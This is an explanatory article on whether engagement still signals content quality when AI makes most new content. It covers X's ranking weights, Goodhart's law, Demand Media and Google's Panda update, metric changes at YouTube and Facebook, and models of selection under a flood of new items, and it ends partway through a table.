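# Engagement as a quality signal when most new content is made by AI

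## How platforms use engagement to judge content

Engagement is an audience's recorded behaviour towards an item, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares, plays and purchases. Social networks, video sites, music services and online shops all log it, and they largely rank items by the engagement they have received or that a model expects them to receive. In this engagement-based ranking, platforms use engagement as a proxy for quality, which is hard to measure. They assume that people mostly click on, finish, share and buy things worth having.

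Platforms began using engagement to judge content when people had to write, film or record every item. Generative AI has since brought the cost of a passable article, picture, song or video close to zero, and producers can also use it to tailor items to attract more engagement. Researchers have used models, experiments and field data to study whether engagement can still identify valuable work, and their results do not all agree. Weighing those results requires a basic understanding of how feeds use engagement.

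### A new post's route through a feed

The "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because the company has published much of the code. When the first version of the code came out in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the feed used a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use.

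When a user opens the feed on X, the system gathers candidate posts from two main sources, according to the guide to its code (X, 2026). One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches posts from everyone else. Its model turns the user's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an individual's walkthrough of the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 35 end up in the feed.

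Ranking by engagement puts a new post from a small account at a disadvantage, since hardly anyone has reacted to it. Platforms therefore test such posts on a small audience and use the response to decide whether to show them more widely. In the August code, one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, could move up to about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a user's feed even if its score would not have put it there. By December, according to Mick's reading of the newer code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the limit was 50,000 followers and the test ended after two hours or 200 views. Video platforms often test posts on successively larger audiences. In an illustrative example from *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026), about 100 likely viewers see a new video, then about 500 if it does better than the average for similar items, and so on until it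 fails at some stage.

For every candidate post, new or old, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X's guide from May 2026 lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and then adjusts some of the scores. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The posts with the highest scores fill the available places.

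If early viewers respond to a post, the platform shows it to more people. Their reactions give the retrieval model data to match on, and Mick reports that the 1st and 32nd likes each add another way for strangers to find a post. In a system of pools, the same response moves the post into the next pool.

### The score, and what a weight can do

Written out, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

S(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

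where *a* runs over the possible actions, P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *a* on this item, and wₐ is the weight the company has given that action. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main positive weights from August: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights, down to −234 for a report.

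X's formula multiplies the probability that one viewer will react in a given way by a weight, which is 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report. It does not count reactions that have already happened, so the many people who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes misread it. X explained that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). A 2% chance of a like therefore adds 0.01 to the score, while a report probability one-thousandth as large subtracts about 0.005. Past engagement still matters a great deal, because the model learned to make its predictions from what users did before.

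The weights are a company's choice, and they change. In the first version of 2023 a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. Soon afterwards the reply weight was 13.5, with 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, as Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* records. By August 2026 the reply weight had come down to 5, while likes and reposts had the same weights as before. Here are two invented posts under both settings, leaving all other actions aside:

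| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.1875 | 0.145 |
| A provocative opinion | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.2325 | 0.105 |

The opinion ranks first with the older weight, and the photograph with the newer one. The order flips at a reply weight of exactly 9. JOPR also found a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the user and the author follow each other. With that bonus, the photograph scores 0.22 and the opinion 0.33, so the opinion ranks first again. Only the weights change the ranking, since the posts and what the user would do on seeing them stay the same.

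Published code is limited evidence. Outsiders cannot run the full system because the trained models depend on private user data. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun calling an earlier release that year "redacted". The August release added the working weights, but these soon go out of date. By December, according to Mick's reading, a like was worth 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had changed from −43.2 to −55.72.

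### Why platforms rely on engagement

Engagement is the only signal that costs almost nothing to collect, arrives within seconds and exists for every item that anyone has seen. Zou and Xu, one of whom runs a video production team, call user feedback both the cheapest and the most accurate judgement a platform can get, and point out that no platform can hire tens of thousands of editors. The low cost is hard to dispute, but accuracy is a much larger claim, and they do not test it. Ziv Epstein, whose study of X appears in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says platforms made engagement their main metric because it is easy to measure.

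Platforms also have a commercial reason to use engagement. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Platforms can therefore profit from engagement even where it is a poor guide to quality, so their continued use of it is weak evidence that it works as a proxy.

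### What "quality" can mean

Quality here means an item's value to its audience, as judged by the audience on reflection or by experts. Studies measure it in several ways, which are not interchangeable.

One way to measure quality is by usage, meaning how many people read, played or bought an item. Engagement is then a good measure of quality by definition, so usage cannot show whether engagement tracks anything else. Star ratings record people's opinions, but only those of people who chose the item and bothered to rate it. Experts can judge an item using knowledge that its audience may lack. In a study of news on Reddit, Moehring uses a version of expert judgement, measuring an article's quality by its publisher's credibility rating. This scales well, but it rates the publisher rather than the article, so a careless article in a respected newspaper scores highly. Another measure is satisfaction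 on reflection, which is whether people say, when asked afterwards, that they were glad to have seen the item.

A doctor would rate a video that promises a miracle cure for back pain poorly, and so would most of its viewers six months later, but it could still collect millions of views and many five-star ratings from hopeful viewers. A clear guide to getting a deposit back from a landlord might get only a few hundred readers and no ratings, even if any housing lawyer would approve of it and the people who needed it were grateful.

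The gap also appears in data from real feeds. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared each user's algorithmic feed with the feed of accounts the user followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. Such posts are not necessarily low quality, since people can learn from posts that annoy them, but the finding is evidence against treating a reply as a request for more. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* comes closer to measuring satisfaction on reflection because it relies on what users said they wanted. It finds that users did not prefer the political tweets the engagement-based algorithm selected for them.

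How much a platform loses this way depends partly on which behaviour it counts. Narayanan was pleased in 2023 that Twitter's formula seemed to leave out lingering on a post, because ranking by such involuntary signals favours trashy material that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 code counts lingering, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant divided it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Each of the four has a counterpart in feeds.

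Regressional Goodhart occurs because an engagement count reflects both quality and luck, so selecting the items with the highest counts favors lucky items as well as good ones. Suppose a thousand equally mediocre posts are each shown to 100 people, and each viewer has a 5% chance of liking any given post. The average post gets 5 likes, but the luckiest typically gets about 13 and looks more than twice as good as the average. In the simplest model, the count is M = Q + E, where quality Q and noise E are independent and normally distributed. An item whose count is *m* above average then has an expected quality *m* · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) above average. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the item's apparent advantage is due to luck on average.

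In the extremal case, engagement tracks quality over the ordinary range but not far outside it. A post with thirty replies has probably interested people more than a post with three, but one with thirty thousand may well have started a fight. A system that maximizes engagement selects posts from the extreme range, where engagement no longer tracks quality.

Causal Goodhart concerns features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, if forty-minute video essays do well because their makers had forty minutes of material, padding a thin script to forty minutes adds length without adding the material that made the others do well.

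Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate gaming of a metric. For example, a post that ends "like if you agree" collects likes because of the request. X has begun to respond to this. Mick found labels in the December code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to a note from X, predicted replies to a post with the reply label do not count towards its ranking, though Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on. Subtler gaming targets whatever test exposure can measure. Zou and Xu describe producers who perfect a video's cover and first three seconds, which test exposure measures well, and neglect the substance, which it hardly measures.

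In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If very large gaps are rare enough, over-optimising wastes effort. If the distribution has a long tail, so that a few items have enormous counts unrelated to their worth, over-optimising can make things worse. The theorem does not establish which kind of tail a given feed has.

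### Production cost as a screen

Zou and Xu argue that the difficulty of making content used to act as a first filter, before platforms did any ranking, because few people were both willing and able to make it.

Making an item is profitable on average when p · v > c, where *p* is the chance that it becomes popular, *v* is what it then earns and *c* is what it costs to make. An item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $500 is worth 50 cents on average. If it costs $200 to make, people will make it only for some reason other than money, such as having something to say. If it costs 10 cents, a thousand such items cost $100 and earn $500 on average, and the producer doesn't need to know or care which ones succeed.

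404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* compares mass posting of AI videos to guessing a PIN by trying every number, and argues that the videos are aimed at the ranking algorithm, not people. One of its examples, a short clip of a creature turning into a spider and then into a giraffe in a shopping mall, had 362 million views.

AI has made content faster to produce. Zou and Xu report that their team once needed five days to make a five-minute science video. Now that AI writes the code that draws the pictures, they make three to five a day and check each one. They say they could make twenty a day if they cared only about how the videos look. This is one team's experience, and the platforms have published no figures for this kind of video.

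The old barrier to making content was also a crude filter for skill, money and persistence, which overlap with quality but are not the same as it. It kept out people who had plenty to say but no means of filming it. Content farms, businesses that produce cheap material in bulk to attract traffic, were getting past it long before generative AI. Now that making an item takes almost no money or effort, its existence no longer shows that somebody thought it worth a week's work. The ranking system and its test audiences have to separate careful work from careless work, and the audiences' time does not grow with the supply of content.

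### AI content and AI slop

AI content means text, images, audio or video that AI generated wholly or in substantial part. "Substantial" has no fixed threshold. A study that counts only fully generated articles and one that counts any article with some AI-written paragraphs will report very different shares for the same platform, so each figure needs to be reported with its threshold.

AI slop is a pejorative term for mass-produced AI content that people see as low in effort or quality. Cody Kommers and five co-authors wrote in January 2026 that the term had so far resisted formal definition, and offered three typical properties instead: superficial competence, a mismatch between the effort of making it and the effort of reading it, and suitability for mass production. No test of the file can settle whether something is slop, because that is a judgement, and two people can agree that AI made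 a picture but disagree about whether it is good. A platform that wants to act on slop therefore has to pick some behaviour it can detect. X's code contains an automatic label called "llm slop", which Mick describes as a check on AI-written replies under large accounts.

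## What content farms and earlier metrics showed

Search engines were struggling with cheap, mass-produced content more than a decade before generative AI. The best-documented producer was Demand Media, a Californian company founded in 2006 that owned the how-to site eHow and the health site Livestrong. Zou and Xu treat it as a precursor to the present situation. Demand Media went public in January 2011, a month before Google changed its ranking, so its published accounts show how the change affected its business.

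### How Demand Media chose what to publish

Demand Media picked topics by expected income. Its software estimated what people were typing into search engines, how much advertisers would pay to appear beside an answer, and whether freelancers could write that answer cheaply enough. According to Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2011, the company aimed to make content whose predicted return was above a minimum threshold. It measured the return on each quarter's output as the rate *r* that solves

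C = Σₜ Rₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where C is what the content cost to make and Rₜ is the advertising revenue it brings in during year *t*, less some direct costs. Take an invented article that costs $15 and earns $5 a year for five years. Its return is about 20% a year, which is a good investment. If the writer had spent two days on it and charged $300, the same traffic would never have paid for it. The expected advertising revenue therefore put a ceiling on how much care an article could receive.

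The fees were low, though accounts differ. Zou and Xu, relying on a 2009 magazine profile, give $15 to $20 a piece and more than 4,000 pieces a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* gives $10 to $20 a piece and 5,000 a day. Nicholas Spangler, a reporter laid off by the Miami Herald, worked for Demand Media for about forty hours in July 2010 and described the work in Columbia Journalism Review's *In Demand* (2010). On most days Spangler could choose from around 270,000 topics, which typically paid $3 to $15. The first article, on the medicinal uses of a conifer, took three hours and paid $15. Spangler hadn't spoken to any doctors and thought the article might be wrong. After that, Spangler looked for easy topics, skimped on research, and finished a piece on lawnmower recalls in twenty minutes.

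This is one person's experience, and some of it was positive. Editors did read the work. One rejected Spangler's "How to Set Up a Pony Ride with No Ponies" because it recommended renting a pony, then questioned the next draft because it recommended a yak. Spangler found the articles of a more experienced contributor, who had published around 7,000 pieces, concise and easy to understand. No newspaper or magazine could have afforded to answer some of the questions.

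The clearest abuse was duplication. In Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*, Danny Sullivan described finding three eHow articles on applying for a credit card online. Two had identical titles, and the third title only rearranged the words. A reader needs just one such article, but pages with different wording can match different searches. At the time, about 40% of page views on Demand Media's own sites came from search engines, and a visit could earn advertising money even if the visitor left without an answer. Sullivan thought plenty of the company's content was helpful but still predicted that Google would change its algorithm.

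### How Google's Panda update judged sites

On February 24, 2011, Google announced a change to its search rankings in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States. The update, later known as Panda, ranked sites lower if they copied others or added little, and higher if they had original reporting, research and analysis.

Google kept its ranking signals secret so that producers could not aim at them. However, *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (Google, May 2011) lists 23 questions that the company's engineers asked themselves when writing the algorithms. They include whether you would trust the article, whether you would give the site your credit card number, whether the site has overlapping articles on the same topic with slightly different keywords, and whether the content is mass-produced by a large number of creators,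 so that individual pages get less attention. Clicks on search results are poor evidence on any of these points, because people click before they have seen the page, and a convincing title can draw them to one that disappoints them.

Panda also made it riskier to publish another article. Before, an article that failed had cost its producer only the writer's fee. With Panda, Google warned that low-quality content on part of a site could lower the rankings of the whole site, so any weak article could also reduce traffic to the good ones.

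As a check, Google compared the sites that Panda demoted with those that users had blocked through an extension for its Chrome browser. Panda had not used the blocking data, yet it demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains. This is decent evidence, since people block a site deliberately and usually after seeing it. But the list was short and came only from people who had installed the extension in its first week, and Google did not report how many good sites Panda had demoted by mistake.

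The first version of Panda also missed eHow, the most famous content farm. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, cited data from the search-analytics firm Sistrix showing that the update had hit eHow's competitor Mahalo but not eHow. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language users, applied it to more obscure sites and began to use data on which sites users blocked in some cases where it was confident. The new signals affected about 2% of US queries, far fewer than the original update. Demand Media, eHow's owner, said the site's traffic began to decline that quarter. Google had changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change affected eHow.

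### What happened to the business

Demand Media's monthly visitors fell from 75.5 million in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July, the Los Angeles Times reported, and its shares fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 in October. Some of the audience came back after the company responded much as Google would have wanted. It required eHow's contract writers to know their subjects, deleted thousands of redundant articles, and halved its spending on cheap how-to pieces.

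The recovery did not last. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2013 records further drops in visits from Google that together exceeded any earlier drop. eHow's US visitors fell by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. In the last quarter of 2015, Demand Media's content revenue was 44% lower than a year earlier. The company attributed this mainly to eHow's shrinking traffic and lower advertising yields. By then its new chief executive was moving the company towards e-commerce, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Content Sites Falling Short*.

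So Google could greatly reduce a content farm's traffic, but doing so took several years and repeated changes. It is less clear whether searchers were better off, because eHow's traffic would have fallen even if the pages that replaced its own were worse.

The 2013 accounts also point to a weakness in judging whole sites. Demand Media had long supplied articles to other publishers, including newspapers like the San Francisco Chronicle. In 2013 these publishers' websites became the main outlet for its freelancers' new work, and Google's changes had so far had little effect on traffic to those sites. Demand Media may have had other reasons for the shift, but the same freelancers' articles could now benefit from a newspaper's standing.

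### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggested videos favoured videos with many views, and a view took only a click. Producers responded with misleading titles and preview images. YouTube acknowledged that its system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and said it would favour videos that people watched over those they clicked on and abandoned. It changed suggested videos in March and search in October, according to The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012).

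Suppose YouTube shows two videos to 1,000 people each. One has a misleading title and gets 100 clicks, but each viewer leaves after 15 seconds. The other has an honest title and gets 40 clicks, and each viewer watches all three minutes. The misleading video gets more views, but its total watch time is only 25 minutes, compared with 120 minutes for the honest one.

Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the change at YouTube, told Business Insider about calls from producers of misleading videos whose views and advertising income had collapsed. One had quit a job to make the videos and now expected to miss mortgage payments. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if misleading videos had stopped being rewarded.

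YouTube summed up its tests of the new ranking as "less clicking, more watching". It had designed the ranking to maximise watching, so the tests show that the ranking worked as intended, but not that viewers were happier. YouTube also had a commercial reason to want more watching, having noted that the average household spent several hours a day on television.

Watch time also has a flaw: it favors longer videos. If the same 40 people click on a twenty-minute video and give up halfway, it collects 400 minutes and easily beats the three-minute video that answered everyone's question. Watch time also counts a compulsive hour the same as a worthwhile one. By 2019, seven years after watch time replaced clicks, YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time" (Fortune, 2019). It was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. It was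 also intended to answer criticism that YouTube was addictive and socially corrosive, and to please advertisers.

### Facebook: from time spent to comments and reshares

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would give priority to posts that got friends and family talking to each other, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions". In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that included the points system behind it: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment.

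A comment takes more effort than a like, so it is plausibly better evidence that a post mattered to someone, but people also put effort into arguing. Facebook's researchers warned in internal memos that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought comments and reshares. One Polish party told the company that, by its own estimate, the ranking change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, though parties had other reasons to go negative. A Facebook spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades.

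The later fixes are more informative because Facebook could measure the effect of changing one weight. From 2017 it had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. It lowered the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported in 2021, again from internal documents, that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall.

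### Search after generative AI

Google's current rules on mass-produced content keep much of the thinking behind Panda. In February 2023 Google said it would reward good content however it was produced, and that using AI did not in itself break its rules. In March 2024 it added a policy against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. The policy applies whether people, software or both wrote the pages, so it could cover Demand Media's three credit-card articles, which were written by people.

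At the same time, Google added a rule against "site reputation abuse", in which a site publishes outside material to exploit its own good ranking. The rule addresses a weakness close to the one that farm articles hosted by newspapers had exposed a decade earlier. Buying the whole site is another way to benefit from its ranking. In September 2026, Futurism reported on three brothers who had bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms. The brothers say the sites get 50 million page views a month.

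Estimates of how much AI writing the web contains depend on AI detectors, models that classify writing as human or AI from the text itself. The search-marketing firm Graphite ran one on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025, and counted an article as AI content if the detector classified more than half of its text as AI-written. By late 2024, such articles made up about half of new publications. Graphite found that AI content made up only about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google's results.

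Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the odds of a ranking article being AI content were about one to six, compared with even odds for a new article. That would make ranking a strong filter, but some of the gap may have nothing to do with quality. Established sites and older pages have had years to earn links from other sites, and a new AI article usually has neither advantage. Detectors also make mistakes, and they are most likely to miss carefully edited AI text, which is also the AI text most likely to rank. The data end in May 2025, so they do not cover articles made with the models that producers use now.

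### When every item cost money

Google, YouTube and Facebook fixed their metrics, in some cases several times, and the fixes hurt at least some of the people who had exploited the old metrics. But producers in that period still had to pay for each item, and the cost kept some material from being made.

At 5,000 items a day and $15 each, Demand Media would have owed its freelancers $75,000 a day, or about $27 million a year, so it could not afford to answer every question. The writer Clay Shirky told Spangler that the company would eventually run out of questions it could answer at a profit, and by the end of 2013 Demand Media reported that new eHow topics with the same broad appeal had become hard to find. Generating articles with AI for a few cents each removes most of that limit.

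Google's demotions also hurt content farms because the farms had paid for their articles. Demand Media wrote off $5.9 million in 2011, $2.1 million in 2012 and $2.4 million in 2013 for articles it deleted in response to the changes in search. A producer whose articles cost almost nothing loses little by deleting them and can publish a new batch on another site the same week.

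## Models of selection when supply multiplies

Theorists disagree about what happens when a platform has far more new items but no more viewers to judge them. Zou and Xu expect the ranking system to lose its ability to tell good items from mediocre ones, while the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel show how a larger supply can leave audiences with more good items even if average quality falls. Both models are simple enough to work through by hand, which helps show where they differ.

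### A fixed budget of test views

Every test view costs somebody a few seconds on an item that may be poor. Suppose a platform can spend εX views a day on testing, N new items arrive each day, and one view yields on average *c* bits of information about an item's quality. Zou and Xu point out that each item then gets at most

cεX / N

bits. The audience's time limits the top of the fraction, so if N grows a hundredfold, each item gets a hundredth of the information.

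If a platform divides a million daily test views equally among 10,000 new videos, each video gets 100 viewers. The platform measures the completion rate, the share of viewers who watch to the end. If a proportion *p* of people would finish a video, the standard error of the rate among *n* viewers is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a mediocre video that 30% of people would finish, this is 4.6 percentage points with 100 viewers. If ten times as many videos arrive and the number of test views stays the same, each video gets 10 viewers, and the standard error rises to 14.5 points.

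Suppose 40% of people would finish a good video, and the platform promotes any video with a completion rate above 35%. With 100 viewers each, about 82% of good videos and 12% of mediocre ones pass. With 10 viewers each, the figures are 62% and 35%, so the test still favours good videos, but not by much.

The platform could instead keep 100 viewers per video and do more testing. But if untested videos make up 10% of what people watch now, a tenfold increase in supply would fill the entire feed with them. Zou and Xu conclude that a platform can only compromise between noisier tests and a worse feed.

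### When good items become rarer

Zou and Xu also expect mass-produced material to grow much faster than work by people with something to say, so that good items become a smaller share of supply. Their example is a fairly accurate test that 90% of good items and 10% of mediocre ones pass.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 items (5%) are good. The test passes 450 good items and 950 mediocre ones, so about 32% of the items that advance are good. If supply then grows to a million items while the number of good ones stays at 500, good items are 0.05% of supply. The test still passes 450 good items, but it also passes 99,950 mediocre ones, so less than 0.5% of the items that advance are good.

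Zou and Xu seem to overstate the problem when they say that even very accurate testing cannot make selection work once the base rate has fallen this far. All 450 good items remain, and the platform can test the survivors again. Each round multiplies the odds that an item is good by nine, so after three rounds about 27% of the remaining items are good, nearly the share that one round used to give. The first round takes 100 million views, because the platform shows each of a million items to 100 people, but the next two rounds together add only about 11 million.

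Repeated testing filters out mediocre items only if they passed by luck, because they are unlikely to be lucky every time. A mediocre item that passed because of an attractive cover will probably pass again.

Zou and Xu combine noisier tests and rarer good items in a simulation with three layers of testing. At the original level of supply, the layers show an item to 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers. Each layer has a fixed total number of views. Good items start at 5% of supply, and in the main version their number does not grow.

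| New items, relative to the start | Good items as a share of supply | Good items as a share of the top layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7% | Almost all |
| 10 times | 0.5% | About 12% |
| 100 times | 0.05% | About 0.1% |

At ten times the supply, testing still raises the share of good items from 0.5% to 12%. At a hundred times, it only doubles the share. Even if good items multiply as fast as everything else, they make up only about 10% of the top layer at a hundred times the supply, again double their share of incoming items.

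The result changes at a much smaller increase in supply if producers aim at the test. If supply triples and all the added items do just well enough on the measured behaviour to pass, good items make up only about 7% of the top layer. They would make up nearly all of it at the same supply if producers did not aim at the test. Adding test viewers would not fix this, because it would only make a misleading measurement more precise.

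All these parameters are illustrative. The hundredfold case is based on what the first author's team could produce if it stopped checking its videos, and the paper does not state the completion rates it assumes for good and mediocre items. Zou and Xu tried halving and doubling each parameter. The share of good items in the top layer always fell as supply grew, but the point at which it dropped below half ranged from about three to forty times the original supply. Doubling three parameters in the platform's favour moved that point to between fifty and nearly two hundred times, but tests then took up 20% of users' time. The model therefore indicates the direction of the effect, but not the level of supply at which a platform should start to worry.

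### Testing fewer items

The simulation spreads test views over every new item, but a platform doesn't have to. If good items multiply as fast as the rest, the platform could pick 10,000 of the million new items at random, show each one to 100 viewers, and ignore the others. About 5% of the sample would be good, the same share as before the increase, so the top layer would be as good as before too. The poor result for this case therefore comes from spreading test views too thinly. Sampling would hurt the makers of the 990,000 ignored items, about 49,500 of which are good.

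Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, in which someone must find a good option in a limited number of tries. *Pure-Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits with General Arm Reservoirs* (Aziz, Jamieson and Aslam, 2018) covers the case with effectively infinitely many options. The number of tries needed to find a good one depends on how good it has to be, how sure one wants to be, and how quality is distributed among the options. The paper's algorithm builds on successive halving, which tries a set of options, drops the worse half and gives the rest more tries. It starts dropping options after trying each one once. Volume alone is therefore less of an obstacle than the simulation suggests, provided that the platform wants only some of the good items. Dilution still makes good items harder to find because it changes the distribution of quality.

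A platform can also waste test views by overestimating how well new items will do. In a common method called Thompson sampling, the system keeps a probability distribution for each item's success rate, draws a rate at random from each distribution, and shows the item with the highest draw. Engineers often centre a new item's distribution on 50%, so when few items do well, the system keeps testing weak ones. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) instead sets the starting distribution so that a new item has a chosen, small probability of winning the draw. This made testing more efficient in a large online experiment with personalised thumbnails. The same principle applies to sorting a million videos from unknown creators, although that is a much harder problem than choosing among thumbnails.

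Some platforms sell extra exposure. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) describes paid promotion on Xiaohongshu and TikTok as a way to reduce the chance that a good post fails because its first audience happened not to like it. Payment also restores a cost for each item, which should deter someone with a million videos more than someone with one, though it favours people with money.

### How early luck compounds

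A lucky test result matters more if it brings an item further exposure. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) models a market of 1,000 items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. People pick one item at a time. With probability β they choose by popularity, and the chance of picking the *r*th most popular item is proportional to r^(−α). Otherwise, the chance of picking an item is proportional to its quality.

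The exponent α sets how strongly popularity-based picks concentrate on the most popular items. When α is 0, all items are equally likely to get one of these picks. When α is 1, the most popular item gets about 13% of them and the top ten get 39%. When α is 2, those shares are 61% and 94%.

The average quality of the picks is 2/3 if everyone goes by quality and 1/2 if everyone goes by popularity, which is no better than choosing at random because the early leaders got ahead by luck. Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated mixtures of the two, with 100 million picks per run. Some weight on popularity helped only when α was near 1, where the best β was about 0.3. People then benefited from what others had found but still looked widely enough to correct mistakes. When α was lower, popularity mostly added noise, and when it was higher, people settled on the early leaders before anyone had learned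 much about the rest.

The benefit may be fragile. An earlier version, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues' *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), used runs a hundredth as long and found that the best β was about 0.4 and that popularity helped over a wider range of α.

Filippo Menczer, who worked on both versions, explained in Nieman Lab's *How “engagement” makes you vulnerable to manipulation and misinformation on social media* (2021) that engagement is an unreliable guide to quality when few people have seen an item, and that the algorithm is then likely to amplify the noise. A flood of new items makes this worse if each one gets fewer early viewers.

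How much worse the problem gets depends on the ranking rule. The simulated users in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) react to posts at random, so differences in exposure don't reflect quality. When the system ranked all posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's reactions in its first hours and its later exposure still reached 0.98. The correlation nearly disappeared under collaborative filtering, which recommends posts that similar users responded to. Feeds that predict each user's reactions probably produce a correlation between these two extremes.

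Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, model how the size of a catalogue affects whether popularity reflects quality. Each user inspects K items, with popular items more likely to be included, and picks the best of them. If popularity has no influence on which items users inspect (α = 0), K = 2 is enough for the popularity ranking to always end up matching the quality ranking, whatever the size of the catalogue, though users then pick many poor items. If popularity does have an influence, with 0 < α ≤ 1, the K needed for the rankings to match grows without limit as the catalogue grows.

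How fast the required K grows with the number of items depends on α. Putting numbers into the formula for the simpler version of the model, in which an item can appear twice on a user's list, gives K = 8 for 1,000 items and K = 13 for 100,000 when α is 1, which seems manageable. When α is 1/2, K goes from 27 to about 260, which is more videos than anyone would compare before choosing one. When α is above 1, the required K stays bounded and is usually small, but the best item takes most of the market.

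This looks like the reverse of what Ciampaglia and colleagues found, since a strong popularity bias works well here. The difference is that in Gaeta and colleagues' model, popularity only gets an item onto the shortlist, where it still has to beat the others on quality. If a growing share of users simply take the most popular item, popularity stops matching quality, and past some point the remaining users can't restore the match however carefully they choose. The standard is also strict, since swapping the best and second-best items counts as a failure even though viewers would hardly notice.

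These models all rank a fixed set of items, while real feeds keep receiving new ones. *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* (2018) models items that arrive over time. In its model, ranking by popularity helps people find good items, but it can spread poor ones faster when people rely on it too much. Correcting popularity for an item's age improved the results. Promoting random items did little for the results and sometimes made them worse, so giving new items a boost is not a safe remedy.

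### More items can mean more good ones

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, start from the fact that nobody can reliably predict which books will succeed. If quality is partly luck, each new book is another draw, and more draws should produce more successes. But AI may also lower average quality. Whether readers benefit depends on which effect is larger among books at the ranks they read.

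Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and supply grows from 1,000 items with a mean of 0 to 5,000 with a lower mean. The 100th best of 1,000 is at the top 10% mark, or 1.28. The 100th best of 5,000 is at the top 2% mark, which is 2.05 above the new mean. The table gives approximate values for these and other ranks.

| Rank by quality | 1,000 items, mean 0 | 5,000 items, mean −0.5 | 5,000 items, mean −1 |
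|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3.24 | 3.18 | 2.68 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.38 | 1.88 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
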